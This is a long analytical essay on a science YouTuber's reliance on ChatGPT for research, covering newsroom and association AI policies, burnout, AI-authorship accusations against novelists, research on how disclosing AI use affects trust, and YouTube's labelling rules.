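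There are still practical reasons to be strict about wording. A writer who resolves never to paste in a chatbot's sentences can more or less tell whether she has kept to that, but she can't promise that nothing she read influenced her. Daphne Ippolito, who researches language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scientific American that people who rely heavily on AI for help with writing start to communicate like it, even when they are expressing something they sincerely mean. Keeping chatbots out of the drafting should reduce that risk, though someone who spends her days reading generated notes might pick up the style anyway.

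It would be better to draw the line one step earlier, so that a chatbot could look for papers but the communicator would read them and make all her own notes. She would keep most of the time savings that Dihal values, and any thesis would have to rest on her own reading. The chatbot's selection could still be lopsided, so she would need to follow some citations herself. Green could adopt this approach by adding one rule, which would exclude the generated notes he said he had relied on too much.

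### What newsrooms and associations require

The US National Association of Science Writers, which has about 2,800 members, accepted a version of this compromise two years before Green did. In *NASW issues statement on generative A.I. tools*, it committed itself to not using generative AI in place of human writers and editors, but accepted that individual journalists might experiment cautiously with it when compiling research or summarising information. The Publication Plan's *AI in scientific reporting* covered the statement in May 2024.

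Several science magazines now have more detailed rules. Scientific American's *Standards and Ethics*, last updated in April 2026, permits AI to assist with research, idea generation, transcription and production. The magazine promises to prominently disclose any substantive use beyond those, and doesn't accept AI-generated pitches or drafts from freelancers. Like Green, its journalists can therefore research with AI without a specific duty to tell readers, although the magazine also promises more generally to disclose its use of AI "where appropriate".

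Undark's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* compares AI as a research aid to Google Search or Wikipedia. Reporters must verify anything they learn from AI against original sources, and the magazine's research team then checks their articles again. Undark won't publish text that AI has generated or line-edited. It tolerates light copy-editing by AI, though the line between the two kinds of editing is probably hard to draw. The magazine won't invite contributors back if they submit work that AI substantially produced.

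Quanta, a mathematics and science magazine, doesn't publish stories drafted or edited with AI. Under its *AI Editorial Policy*, updated in March 2026, staff treat generative AI output as "unvetted source material". The *AI Editorial Policy* (2025) of The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, contains the same phrase. Both publications ask contributors to tell their editors about any use of generative AI, but promise readers a label only when the use is substantial. Under Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Policy*, writers also agree not to use generative AI to write copy and to disclose any use of AI.

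Unlike Green's rules, these newsrooms involve a second person. An editor who knows that a writer began with a chatbot can ask which papers she read and what she looked for afterwards. The correction cards in the July episode suggest that Complexly has fact-checkers, but Green's five promises don't mention them. On a channel he runs himself, he would be relying on his own memory of a process that he recently said was unclear to him.

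The Canadian association has come closest to addressing generated notes. Under its June 2025 guidelines, members should always disclose the use of generative AI in creating content. In his talk, Lavender listed summarisation among the suitable uses, but "original research synthesis" among those to avoid or limit. A chatbot's notes on a subject are usually a synthesis, since they combine several studies and involve choosing which ones matter, rather than condensing a single text. A Canadian member who followed this advice would be more cautious with such notes than Green's rules require.

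*AI is here to stay, so let's learn to use it responsibly* is an interview with Núria Saladié, a researcher at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, about ten principles for using AI that Spanish-speaking communicators drew up together. Conference speakers proposed 26 statements, a working group reduced them to ten, and more than 100 communicators in Spain and Latin America then commented on them. The principles include transparency and avoiding stereotypes. People can sign a pledge, but nobody can enforce the principles. Saladié sees nothing wrong with using AI "if you do it well". She uses ChatGPT for background information and a tool called Consensus to find journal papers.

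Some people would use AI for the writing as well. In *Science Popularization Writing in the Age of Generative AI*, Zhang (2026) argues for treating it as "conditional writing infrastructure" that requires human judgement. Zhang writes that AI can simplify language and adapt a text for different audiences, but may also oversimplify, make styles more alike and blur who the author is.

The case for AI editing is strongest for people who work in a second language. Weitkamp and colleagues found that Brazilian science journalists were more likely than those in India or the UK to use AI tools to help them do so. A ban on AI editing would make little difference to Green, a novelist writing in his first language, but a Brazilian writing in English might lose her most affordable editor. New Zealand's Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with scientists' comments, allows for such cases in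 its *AI Disclosure Policy for Experts*. The centre strongly prefers researchers to use their own words but accepts AI help with drafting if they explain what they did, and it expects the thinking and analysis to remain theirs.

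## The case that overwork and suspicion were the real problem

In his five rules, Green treats what went wrong in July as a problem with how he used AI. Lindsay, in her essay for Embedded, thinks his real trouble was burnout, and that all creators will soon face it. She doesn't defend chatbots or use AI herself, and jokes that she prefers to burn out "the old fashioned way". Axios focused on the accusers, arguing that suspicion of AI has become so strong that an accused person can hardly give an answer that satisfies them.

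### What Green blamed

Lindsay bases her case on Green's own words. She cites his remark on X about having taken on too much and the Reddit comment in which he wrote that his dopamine came from "interacting with LLMs" and then, after an ellipsis, from "doing more and more and more and more". She stresses the second phrase, which she takes to mean that Green was hooked on producing things and that ChatGPT was only the means.

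Some of the coverage went beyond what Green wrote. Some of it called him addicted, and Pearl called him a living testament to the theory that too much AI "melts content creators' brains", though Pearl acknowledged that Green might put it differently.

The full passages support Lindsay only in part. Green named language models before he mentioned doing more. In the next sentence he called the habit "careless" and said it had "disconnected me from where people are on this". Long hours don't by themselves make someone misjudge how his fans feel about AI. And if Green had been well rested but had the same habit, he would still have complained about losing his own ways into a topic. Rogelberg quotes another line that is closer to the language of compulsion: "I have not been managing my impulses well." Green didn't say whether the impulse was to open ChatGPT or to start another project.

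Green's response also supports both explanations. The pauses reduced his workload, but the rules of 7 August restrict his use of AI without limiting how much he produces. He may have written them partly to reassure his fans, but he evidently didn't think rest would be enough. Overcommitment probably explains why he relied so heavily on ChatGPT, and he believed that relying on it did some harm of its own.

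### Whether AI saves work or adds to it

Matthew Zeitlin, a journalist at the climate news site Heatmap, pointed out that Green "was actually experiencing AI-assisted productivity increases". Axios quoted the remark and added that AI leaders promise exactly these increases. On that view, the product Green apologised for had worked as advertised.

Zeitlin is right if productivity means papers found per hour. But Green thought the resulting work was worse, and measuring only speed wouldn't show that. Faster research also doesn't shorten people's working days if they fill the time they save with new projects.

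Two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, saw employees do just that. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan studied an American technology company with about 200 employees for eight months and described their findings in the Harvard Business Review. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they observed staff on site two days a week from April to December 2025 and conducted about forty interviews with people in engineering, product, design and other roles. Ye told Laura Counts, in an interview for Berkeley's business school, that they had started without a hypothesis about whether AI reduces work.

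The researchers found that AI intensified work in three ways. Employees took on tasks that a colleague would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so their breaks shrank. They also worked on several tasks at once, with AI running in the background. Often nobody had asked them to do this. Ye described a cycle in which people can do more, so they produce more, and then they and their employers come to expect it.

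Ye was most surprised that employees spoke of momentum while prompting, but some felt busier and less able to switch off when they looked back on their work as a whole. Green similarly described dopamine in the moment and regret afterwards. If the same thing happened to him, an AI problem and a burnout problem would have made each other worse, so it makes little sense to ask which one he had.

The study can't show that this happened. It covers one company, the research is still in progress, and the researchers had no similar company without AI to compare it with. Green already had a reputation for taking on too much, as the fans' counter of days since his last new project suggests, and ChatGPT may have made that habit easier to indulge.

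The study of "AI brain fry" that Rogelberg brought up in her report on Green is larger but fits him less well. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) draws on a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. It defines brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond what a person's mind can handle. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of respondents who used AI said they had experienced it. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* gives rates by occupation, from 26% in marketing to around 9% among managers and leaders.

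Respondents who used up to three AI tools reported that their productivity had risen, while those who used four or more reported much lower productivity (Fortune, 2026). Green has mentioned only ChatGPT. The strain came largely from supervising AI, and handing it repetitive tasks could protect people from emotional exhaustion, according to BCG's summary of the study. Searching for papers is fairly repetitive, so ChatGPT might have spared Green some strain.

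The survey also can't separate cause from effect. BCG ran it once, in January 2026, and the people who added a fourth tool may already have been overstretched. Search Engine Journal reported that Julie Bedard, a co-author, called the results an early warning rather than a reason to stop using AI.

### Pressure as an excuse

Green's critics can accept all of this and still blame him. Plagiarism Today, whose writer has studied plagiarism for decades, finds it obvious that an overcommitted man would be tempted by AI. But the writer hears the same excuse from "out-and-out plagiarists". He doesn't equate Green's conduct with theirs, but he is alarmed to hear such a prominent person reason the same way.

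Pressure explains why Green took a shortcut, but whether it was acceptable depends on what the shortcut was. If it is fine to find papers with a chatbot, he needed no excuse for doing so. Presenting a chatbot's account of a subject as his own would be unacceptable even on a relaxed schedule. Deadlines can reduce the blame for a lapse, especially for people who don't control them. A junior scriptwriter with a weekly quota could fairly blame whoever set it. Green had more control over his workload, since he co-founded his company and chose to run two puzzle games and a personal channel as well.

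Green faced some of the outside pressure that Dihal described to Scientific American, since a creator who slows down may lose viewers to one who doesn't. That pressure is a reason for platforms and sponsors to expect less of creators, and for Green's peers to be slow to condemn him. Even so, his viewers got a video whose preparation he later regretted.

### Neither denial nor disclosure

Axios argues that AI accusations have become a "purity test" that can wreck a career or a deal almost overnight. Denying AI use or disclosing how it was used may not protect the accused. The article adds that people disagree about what counts as AI. Deadline, a film trade site, drew criticism for a headline implying that director Gregg Araki had used AI in his film *I Want Your Sex*. The technology was a kind of audio processing much older than language models.

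Green's post contained both a denial and a disclosure, and Cobb writes that this was when "things got ugly". Because the post did both, it is hard to tell which half angered people. Green also made the admission only after viewers had accused him, so his experience is little evidence of what happens to a creator who discloses before being accused.

The test didn't ruin him either, and even Donaldson doesn't expect him to lose any business. Axios has a stronger case about the line itself. Green couldn't prove that he had improvised four words, and if he did improvise them, viewers condemned him for something he hadn't done. Their suspicion still led to a fair complaint, because it revealed a reliance on generated notes that Green himself thought was bad for his work.

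### Jerry Falade's book deal

Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, lost far more than Green did in the same week. Minotaur Books, part of Macmillan, had won his first crime novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, and a second book in an auction among 14 publishers, reportedly for between $2 million and $4 million. Falade's own agents withdrew the novel on 29 July, the day of Green's "pushback" episode, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026).

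Falade's agents told publishers they could no longer authenticate how the manuscript had evolved "from origin to completion". In their email, quoted in Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026), they said they had asked Falade about AI during the submission process and trusted his assurance that he hadn't used it for writing or editing. After an editor raised questions, they spoke to him again. They said aspects of his story changed and that they needed "total faith" in a client, but they did not say that AI had written the book.

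Falade told the Wall Street Journal that he had used AI for research but not for writing, which is also how Green describes his own practice. He says nobody asked him about AI, but the agents' email contradicts this. KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026) reports that he also feared someone had run the book through faulty detection software, which his agent denied. He says he has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages showing how the book developed, according to SmarterArticles.

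Plagiarism Today reasons that the agents must have had serious reservations, because they gave up a commission of probably at least $300,000. That seems right, but an agency that sold a book of doubtful authorship could lose the trust of every publisher it deals with, which might cost it more than the commission. The agents' decision shows that they were worried, but it doesn't show that Falade lied, and they haven't publicly explained what changed in his account.

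Publishers also have a commercial reason for caution. According to KERA's summary of a 2025 US Copyright Office report, AI-generated material gets copyright protection only where a person has contributed enough of the expression, and writing prompts isn't enough. A publisher could pay millions for a novel that others were free to copy. Axios cites a Deadline report that the decision came down to money. But copyright protects wording, so this concern wouldn't apply to a novelist who only used a chatbot for research. It also has little to do with why Green's fans were upset.

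A case from November 2026 supports Axios better. The British agent Sara O'Keefe dropped Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, whose first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, had already sold in several countries. O'Keefe's letter to colleagues, which Kathleen Schmidt reproduced on Substack, acknowledges that Mertens had shown her eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plans, but a "significant question-mark" remained. The detection program Pangram had flagged the book, though two others apparently had not. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that Mertens denies the claim. It is hard to see what evidence could clear an accused writer if eleven drafts are not enough.

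Other people have come through with much less damage. Steven Rosenbaum admitted using ChatGPT and Claude to research, write and edit *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI in which readers had found apparently invented quotations. He took responsibility and is correcting future editions, according to Northeastern Global News' *Book publishing's AI panic is here*. His offence was plainly worse than anything Green has admitted. The Oscars now bar AI creations from winning the acting and writing prizes, but otherwise a film's use of AI neither helps nor harms its chances of a nomination. Tolerance of AI use therefore varies widely, which is a different kind of unfairness from a standard nobody can meet.

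### Whether the penalties fall equally by race

Donaldson thinks race accounts for some of this variation. She writes that the few people who have faced "pushback or repercussions" over alleged AI use have not been white, while James Frey, a white novelist, used AI in his latest book and "didn't lose a dime". Falade made a similar charge in a statement to the Guardian, saying that three Black authors had won major deals in 2026 and that these deals were later cancelled or disrupted because of suspicions about AI.

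Donaldson's claim rests on three dissimilar cases. Falade lost his deal. Hachette cancelled Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* after online accusations, and Ballard said that an acquaintance she had hired to work on an earlier, self-published version had used AI (Katsha, 2026, *$2M Book Deal for Black Author Falls Apart Over AI Use Allegations*). The Atlantic reported that H.M. Wolfe's romance *Daggermouth* contained substantial AI text, but Wolfe denies using AI and her publisher has rejected the accusation.

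Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, especially when a columnist has picked them to make a point. Green is a white man who faced pushback over AI, so Donaldson's claim can only be about lasting penalties. Writers from outside the usual centres of publishing have faced other accusations. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) describes a dispute over a winning story in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, in which critics also accused a judge, the Jamaican author Sharma Taylor, of writing a blurb with AI.

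The suspicion of bias is reasonable, because an agent deciding whether to believe an unknown author must rely mostly on instinct, which prejudice can easily affect. To test it, someone would need to count the white authors who came under similar suspicion and kept their contracts, which neither Donaldson nor Katsha does.

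## The case for telling the audience, and what telling does to trust

Creators who want to avoid suspicion can tell viewers how they use AI before anyone accuses them. Joe Hanson, the PBS host, comes close to making this the only rule. He told Scientific American that people who look for a universal standard "will always find themselves wanting", because different audiences accept different uses. He thinks communicators should be open about what they do, listen to the reaction and "use that as your answer" on whether to carry on.

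On this view, disclosing to the audience that AI played a part, and what it did, matters more than what limits a communicator sets on its use. A channel could refuse AI altogether or let it write every script, provided its viewers knew and accepted it. Green's five rules don't require him to mention ChatGPT, a gap that Hanson's advice would fill. But disclosure works only if viewers notice and understand it, and if it doesn't reduce trust so much that few communicators will risk it.

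### Standards without an editor

Adam Ragusea wants firmer standards than a host and his viewers can agree on by themselves. In his video about the controversy, which UTS quotes, he asked how people are "setting and enforcing editorial standards within fact-based media businesses online". Enforcement is the hard part because a YouTuber who owns his channel, unlike a newspaper reporter, has no editor to answer to if he misuses a chatbot.

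Chris Hall, who wrote the UTS article, thinks YouTubers already have more standards than outsiders suppose. He interviewed makers of "serious" or "fact-based" videos for his doctorate and found that they share norms, usually unwritten, much like those in a journalists' code. They try to get facts right, correct their errors, show their sources, and disclose sponsorships and other commercial deals. Hall stresses that no regulator or YouTube policy forces creators to follow these norms, and that sensational videos would earn more. He slightly overstates the lack of regulation, since American consumer law, for example, requires creators to disclose sponsorships.

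According to Hall, audiences and other creators enforce standards. His example is Johnny Harris, who left the news site Vox to become a full-time YouTuber. At least four other channels published videos fact-checking him, and critics faulted his accuracy, his openness about sources and his commercial disclosures. Harris engaged with his critics and changed his practices, and he now links to sources in his video descriptions.

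But Harris's critics could compare what he said on screen with the evidence. If they had suspected him of using ChatGPT to choose his papers, they couldn't have checked that the same way. People find out about that kind of use only when a creator mentions it or makes a slip, so the system Hall describes can't police it without disclosure.

Whether the norm about showing sources covers a chatbot depends on how the communicator uses it. Journalists don't credit Google for finding a paper, and a chatbot that supplies a list of links does much the same job. AI-generated notes are different because the communicator learns the subject from them, so linking only to the papers behind the notes leaves out what he actually read.

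In *Your Personal AI Policy*, a ten-minute WNYC radio segment from 13 August, Marina Bolotnikova, a senior reporter for Vox's Future Perfect section, argued that people who use AI need their own policy for it. Green, for example, prepared the July episode under great pressure, which is a bad time to decide how much of the reading to hand over to ChatGPT. Someone who has decided beforehand only has to stick to the decision, and if they publish it, other people can hold them to it.

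Josh Comeau, who teaches web development online, has done this. In *My Personal AI Policy*, last updated on 20 November 2026, he promises that "every word you read on this blog was written by me". He doesn't let AI suggest ideas, outline a post or comment on a draft. He discloses that he used one AI-generated picture, for a post about AI, and that he uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to speed up his coding. A reader who cares about his prose but not his code can find out whether AI helped write it, although she has only his word for it.

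Some people, such as the art historian Sonja Drimmer, object to AI policies of any kind. In *You Do Not Need an AI Policy* (2026), which is about universities, she argues that guidelines give AI products a permanent and legitimate place in an institution, so even people who draft them to resist AI are "inadvertently doing the industry's work". Her argument applies better to a department that sets rules for its staff than to a creator whose viewers have asked whether he uses AI. Even answering that he never does amounts to a policy, and if he doesn't answer, his viewers have to guess.

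### What YouTube requires

YouTube has its own disclosure system, but it covers almost nothing that viewers complained about in July. As of October 2026, *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to declare realistic-looking material that AI has generated or meaningfully altered. This applies if a video makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a realistic scene that never occurred. It also applies to AI-generated music when the music is the main focus.

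YouTube asks creators about AI when they upload a video, then adds a label to the player or the description. It may also add a label without the creator's declaration if the creator used YouTube's AI tools, if its systems detect AI, or if the file contains C2PA metadata, a standard record of a file's origin and edits. Creators who consistently fail to declare AI content risk losing the video or their place in the YouTube Partner Programme, through which they earn money.

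YouTube doesn't require creators to disclose AI help with outlines, scripts, thumbnails, titles, infographics or generating ideas. Its earlier announcement, *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*, also exempted scripts and content ideas. The exemptions don't mention research by name, but nothing on the list of things creators must disclose resembles it.

YouTube's rules therefore did not require Green to mention ChatGPT, and would not have done so even if a chatbot had written the disputed sentence. If AI made the faulty star graphic, the exemption for infographics would probably have covered that too. Creators may even clone their own voices without disclosing it. Under these rules, a host could have a chatbot write a lesson on red dwarfs and a synthetic copy of his voice read it over real telescope pictures, and he would not have to label the video.

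The rules suit their purpose of stopping people from mistaking invented footage for real events, but they don't help viewers who want to know who did the thinking. A viewer who assumes that an unlabeled video involved no AI will often be wrong.

YouTube says that declaring AI content won't limit a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money. However, YouTube won't pay some creators under its separate rules for AI-made videos, according to *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* (McClure, 2026), an article on the technology site Engadget. "AI slop" is a disparaging name for AI-generated material made in bulk with little care.

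### The cost of admitting it

Hanson's advice assumes that an audience will reward candour, or at least not punish it severely. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona report 13 experiments, on tasks ranging from communication and analytics to art, which found that people trust someone less after learning that he used AI. The experiments had over 5,000 participants according to Verdict, a business technology site, and more than 3,000 according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in book reviews, but the evidence is substantial either way.

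Trust fell by similar amounts in quite different settings. In the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in a professor dropped by 16% when they learned he had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. On a seven-point scale, a 16% drop would turn a rating of 5 into 4.2. People would notice that, but it is much smaller than the collapse Donaldson predicted for creators who confess.

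Schilke and Reimann explain the penalty in terms of legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job in the way people think proper. Students expect a professor to read their essays, and clients expect a designer to do the design work. Viewers of a science channel presumably expect the host to have read up on the subject, so admitting that ChatGPT did some of that work could offend them in the same way.

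The loss of trust persisted when Schilke and Reimann framed the disclosure in different ways, when participants already knew about the AI use, and whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Reimann said it occurred even among people who used AI frequently. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Many of Green's fans are sceptical of AI, so he could expect a larger loss.

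In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann write that their findings suggest people lose more trust in someone whose AI use is later exposed by others than in someone who discloses it. They don't know whether the loss of trust from disclosure will fade as AI becomes more common and more reliable. Green's experience in 2026 gives little sign that it is fading among viewers of educational video.

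### Labels on news and science

People also tend to rate news lower when it is labelled as AI-generated. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which readers rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, even when the headlines were true and a person had written them. The researchers who ran one experiment thought readers took "AI-generated" to mean that no human had supervised the work. In another, readers trusted AI-labelled articles less, even though they judged them accurate and fair. Listing the articles' sources reduced that effect, which suggests that Green's promise to link to primary sources could help.

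Prajod and colleagues then ran their own experiment on how much detail a disclosure should give. They recruited 40 people around a research institute and excluded six who missed the disclosure in at least one session. The remaining 34 read short political and lifestyle articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. Everyone first read articles without a disclosure. Then one group saw a single line about AI above each article, while the other saw a paragraph that listed what AI had done, stated that a person had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

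| Measure | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the articles, from 3 to 15 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles only | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Sources checked per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Sessions after which readers would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The single-line disclosure did almost no harm to the fictional news outlet, while the paragraph-long one lowered trust in lifestyle articles and discouraged readers from subscribing. Yet 22 of the 34 readers said they preferred the detailed version, and 11 preferred the single line.

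The experiment is too small to settle much, with fewer than 20 people in each group. The disclosures also differed in more than length. For lightly edited articles, the single line mentioned only "an extra layer to the editing process", whereas the paragraph listed help with structure, language and fact-checking. Readers may have been reacting to how much AI use they learned about, in which case the single line did better partly because it revealed less.

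Larger effects of AI labels on what people believe are harder to find. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested labels on a nationally representative sample of British adults. The labels made people think the information was less accurate, but had only limited effects on other responses, such as their interest in it or support for its arguments. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) compared policy messages that were attributed to an expert AI model, attributed to a human policy expert, or left unlabeled. All three versions were almost equally persuasive.

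A disclosure could therefore hurt a communicator's reputation without making his audience less likely to believe him. If so, labels may not make viewers more careful in the way some people hope. Prajod and colleagues found that readers checked sources more after disclosure, but in interviews they said they did so out of interest in the topic more often than out of doubts about trust.

There is less evidence on science. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, gave 69 readers with some expertise in machine learning three versions of research paper abstracts: the authors' original, one edited by a language model, and one the model generated from the full paper. Some readers were told which was which, while others had to guess. Overall, they rated the edited abstracts most favourably and the fully generated ones least favourably. Readers who had to guess did so unreliably, but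 what they believed about an abstract's origin still affected how clear, engaging and credible they found it.

These results show that experts can like AI-edited text and still prefer to think a person wrote it. The results don't transfer easily to a YouTube audience, because the participants had all used language models and more than 80% held or were working towards a doctorate. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, was also small and is now old, so a current one might well have written better abstracts.

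A label's effect also depends on what surrounds it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read Airbnb profiles written by humans. Telling them that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they thought they were looking at a mixture of human and AI work, which is what YouTube offers. Research on credibility warnings has also shown that when only some items carry a warning, people find the others more believable, even after someone explains the labelling policy.

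If AI disclosures work like those warnings, a science communicator who admits to using a chatbot makes rivals who say nothing look more trustworthy, including any who use it more than he does. This is a reason to prefer Ragusea's call for shared standards to letting each host decide. Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that creators would still lose trust by disclosing under a common duty, but the duty would stop them from gaining an advantage by keeping quiet.

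### AI-written text and AI research

Most of this research concerns AI that produced or changed what the audience saw, and Green says he didn't use ChatGPT that way. A viewer who reads "made with AI" under a video about red dwarfs might think a chatbot wrote the script, when the host had only asked it for papers. The label would be loosely true, but it would mislead her in a way that harms the host.

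Disclosing that AI helped with research may damage trust less than disclosing that it helped with writing. Almost all the readers interviewed by Prajod and colleagues assumed that journalists already use AI, and they were content for it to help with rephrasing and structure. People who accept that might also accept a chatbot that looks for studies. But the Green fans who believed his denial were angry about the research alone. They may value the searching and reading more than newspaper readers do because they see it as part of his thinking.

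Of the tasks Schilke and Reimann studied, analytics is the closest to research, but analysing data for a company is still quite different from explaining science to the public. To properly measure how much trust a science communicator loses by disclosing AI use, an experimenter could show people the same science video with one of three statements: that the host found his papers with a chatbot, that he worked from its notes, or that it drafted his script. Green's case suggests that the difference between the first two matters a lot.

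Until someone does this, the sensible course is to disclose AI use specifically and briefly. A host could write, "I used ChatGPT to look for studies, read the ones linked below and wrote the script myself." This takes seconds to read and rules out the worst interpretation. The host could also link to a longer account. Eight of the 11 readers in the news experiment who preferred a single line suggested something similar, with more detail available on request. aeta would still suspect the host of hiding something, but a vague disclosure gives suspicious viewers even more to imagine.

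### Telling viewers or risking exposure

If disclosing AI use reduces trust, a communicator has a selfish reason to keep quiet. Whether silence preserves more trust depends on how likely someone is to find out and how much greater the loss would then be. If *d* is the loss from telling, *e* the loss from exposure and *p* the chance of exposure, the expected loss from silence is *p* × *e*. Telling therefore has the smaller expected loss when *p* is greater than *d*/*e*.

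Suppose that telling viewers lowers trust by 16 points, a figure borrowed loosely from the professor, and that exposure lowers it by twice as much. The second figure is invented, since Schilke and Reimann don't quantify the difference. On average, staying silent would then lose less trust only if the chance of exposure were below one half. For a single video, it almost certainly is. But if each video carries an independent 1% chance of exposure, the chance over 100 videos is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Someone who publishes for twenty years would therefore do better to tell viewers at the start.

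However, using AI for research leaves fewer traces than using it for writing. If the chance of being found out is one in a thousand per video, the risk over 100 videos is below 10%, and a purely selfish host would say nothing. Viewers learned of Green's own use only because he admitted it. Fear of exposure therefore gives hosts the least reason to disclose when viewers most depend on being told. A duty to disclose the use of AI in research has to rest on what communicators owe their audience, because self-interest won't always support it.

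Not every loss of trust is harmful. If scripts based on a chatbot's notes contain more errors or leave more out, viewers who become a little warier after hearing about the notes are better informed. A host who hides his method to keep their trust may be keeping trust he doesn't deserve. The loss of trust is unfair only when it is out of proportion to the risk, as when people rate a true headline lower because it is labeled as AI-generated, though a person wrote it.

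Disclosure also has to reach the audience. Green had recommended AI as a first step in research on Anita Sharma's podcast, and Complexly had a published policy, but many viewers were still astonished in July. A line under the video would have reached more of them, though some might still have missed it. In the news experiment, six of the 40 participants missed or skipped a statement at the top of the page even though the researchers had told them to read it.

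### Viewers who know the host

Participants in the experiments with news and abstracts knew nothing about the writers. Many of Green's viewers have watched him for years, and nobody knows for sure whether this makes a disclosure reduce their trust more or less.

Disclosure could reduce trust less when the audience already knows the creator. A viewer who has seen 300 of Green's videos, and checked a few of his claims, has far more evidence about his reliability than one sentence about ChatGPT can supply. Two readers told Prajod and colleagues that they cared about who was disclosing, because they trusted certain outlets and journalists to use AI responsibly. Earlier research cited in the same paper suggests that readers rely on a news organisation's reputation and prefer a general policy statement to a notice on every routine article.

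But Green's fans thought they knew how he worked and discovered that they didn't. He apologised for "diluting myself in this way", Axios reports. People judging an unknown Airbnb host or reading a labelled abstract can't be let down in that way. Fans may also feel less attached to Green even if they go on believing everything he tells them about stars, and a questionnaire about fairness and accuracy would not measure that change.

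The news experiment took about an hour, so it measured first reactions. Regular viewers have months to see whether a host keeps his promises. Some who were upset in August may have forgiven Green by now, while others will have stopped watching without comment. A large channel could study this without deceiving anyone, by varying the wording and position of truthful disclosures and comparing how many viewers return.

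The 16–20% losses are therefore a poor forecast for someone like Green. Disclosing AI use would probably still lower trust, at least at first, and being exposed would probably lower it more.

### Whose reaction should count

Hanson tells communicators to let the audience's reaction decide, but audiences rarely all react the same way. Akpinar and colleagues sorted even their small group of experts into three camps: Disclosure Advocates, Pragmatic Skeptics and Optimists. Young people who post videos seem fairly relaxed about AI. *YouTube shares data on how creators are using AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports on a survey commissioned by YouTube of nearly 700 people aged 14 to 44 who had posted a video in the past year. Of these, 61% were interested in using AI to insert themselves into videos, an idea that would appall many nerdfighters.

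The people who complain are also unlikely to be typical. Someone who doesn't mind that a host used ChatGPT has little reason to write about it. If 3,000 people posted angry comments about a channel with three million subscribers, there would be one angry commenter for every thousand subscribers. Those commenters might be the channel's most devoted viewers or people who had never watched it, and the host would struggle to tell which from the comments.

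Going by majority opinion wouldn't solve the problem either, because whom to ask depends on the dispute. An audience's approval is weak evidence of accuracy. Knitters knew that SciShow's knitting episode was wrong, however many other viewers enjoyed it, and an audience that accepts AI research may be accepting errors it can't see. When the dispute is about accuracy, the communicator should listen to specialists and check the work.

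Regular viewers have a much better claim to a say in what kind of show they watch. If they are uncomfortable with chatbots being used to prepare Vlogbrothers videos, that is a good reason not to use them, even if the videos turn out to contain no errors. Crash Course students may not mind, so the brothers could reasonably use chatbots differently on each channel, as long as they told each audience what they were doing.

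Disclosure does not settle the objections to how companies trained their models. If it is wrong to use a system built on other people's work without their consent, the audience's approval does not make it right, and the writers and artists concerned may not be watching. Communicators have to decide for themselves whether it is wrong. Viewers who disagree with that decision can choose whether to keep watching only if they have been told about the AI use.

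If a host discloses his AI use from the start but waits a year to ask viewers about it, he will hear mostly from people who didn't mind, because many of those who did will have stopped watching. Hanson's method therefore works best when the host asks before he starts using AI.

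## Whether a phrase can show that AI wrote a script

Viewers would need disclosure less if they could tell when a host was reading a chatbot's words. Many believed Green was doing so when he said "I appreciate the pushback". The phrase is typical of chatbots, but people say it too, and the more often they do, the weaker it is as evidence that AI wrote a script.

### Where the phrase could have come from

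Chatbots' habit of thanking people for correcting them probably comes from training. Companies have people compare a model's replies, then train it to write more like the ones those people preferred. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) cites research that traces chatbots' overuse of certain words to this stage. The people comparing replies presumably also liked gracious answers to criticism.

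The explanation most damaging to Green is that he asked ChatGPT how to answer SoupyTime, objected to its reply, pasted the revised version into his script and read it aloud, including the thanks. That would explain why the thanks appear in a cutaway, when the guest had presumably left. It would also explain the opening words, "A better way to say it", which could easily introduce a chatbot's second attempt.

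Green says he ad-libbed the phrase for SoupyTime, and the wording slightly supports him. A chatbot usually puts its thanks at the start of a reply, but Green's come as an aside in the middle of a sentence. The sentence then continues "is a word is a human invention", without the "that" a chatbot would probably have included. It sounds like someone talking, but people also make a text more conversational when they read it aloud, so these details don't rule out a script.

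Green may also have improvised the phrase because he had read it so often in ChatGPT's replies. Alex Shultz, whom Lindsay quotes, thought this would probably be worse than lying. That is hard to accept, since picking up a phrase deceives nobody, but Shultz presumably meant that the habit would show how much ChatGPT had influenced Green's thinking.

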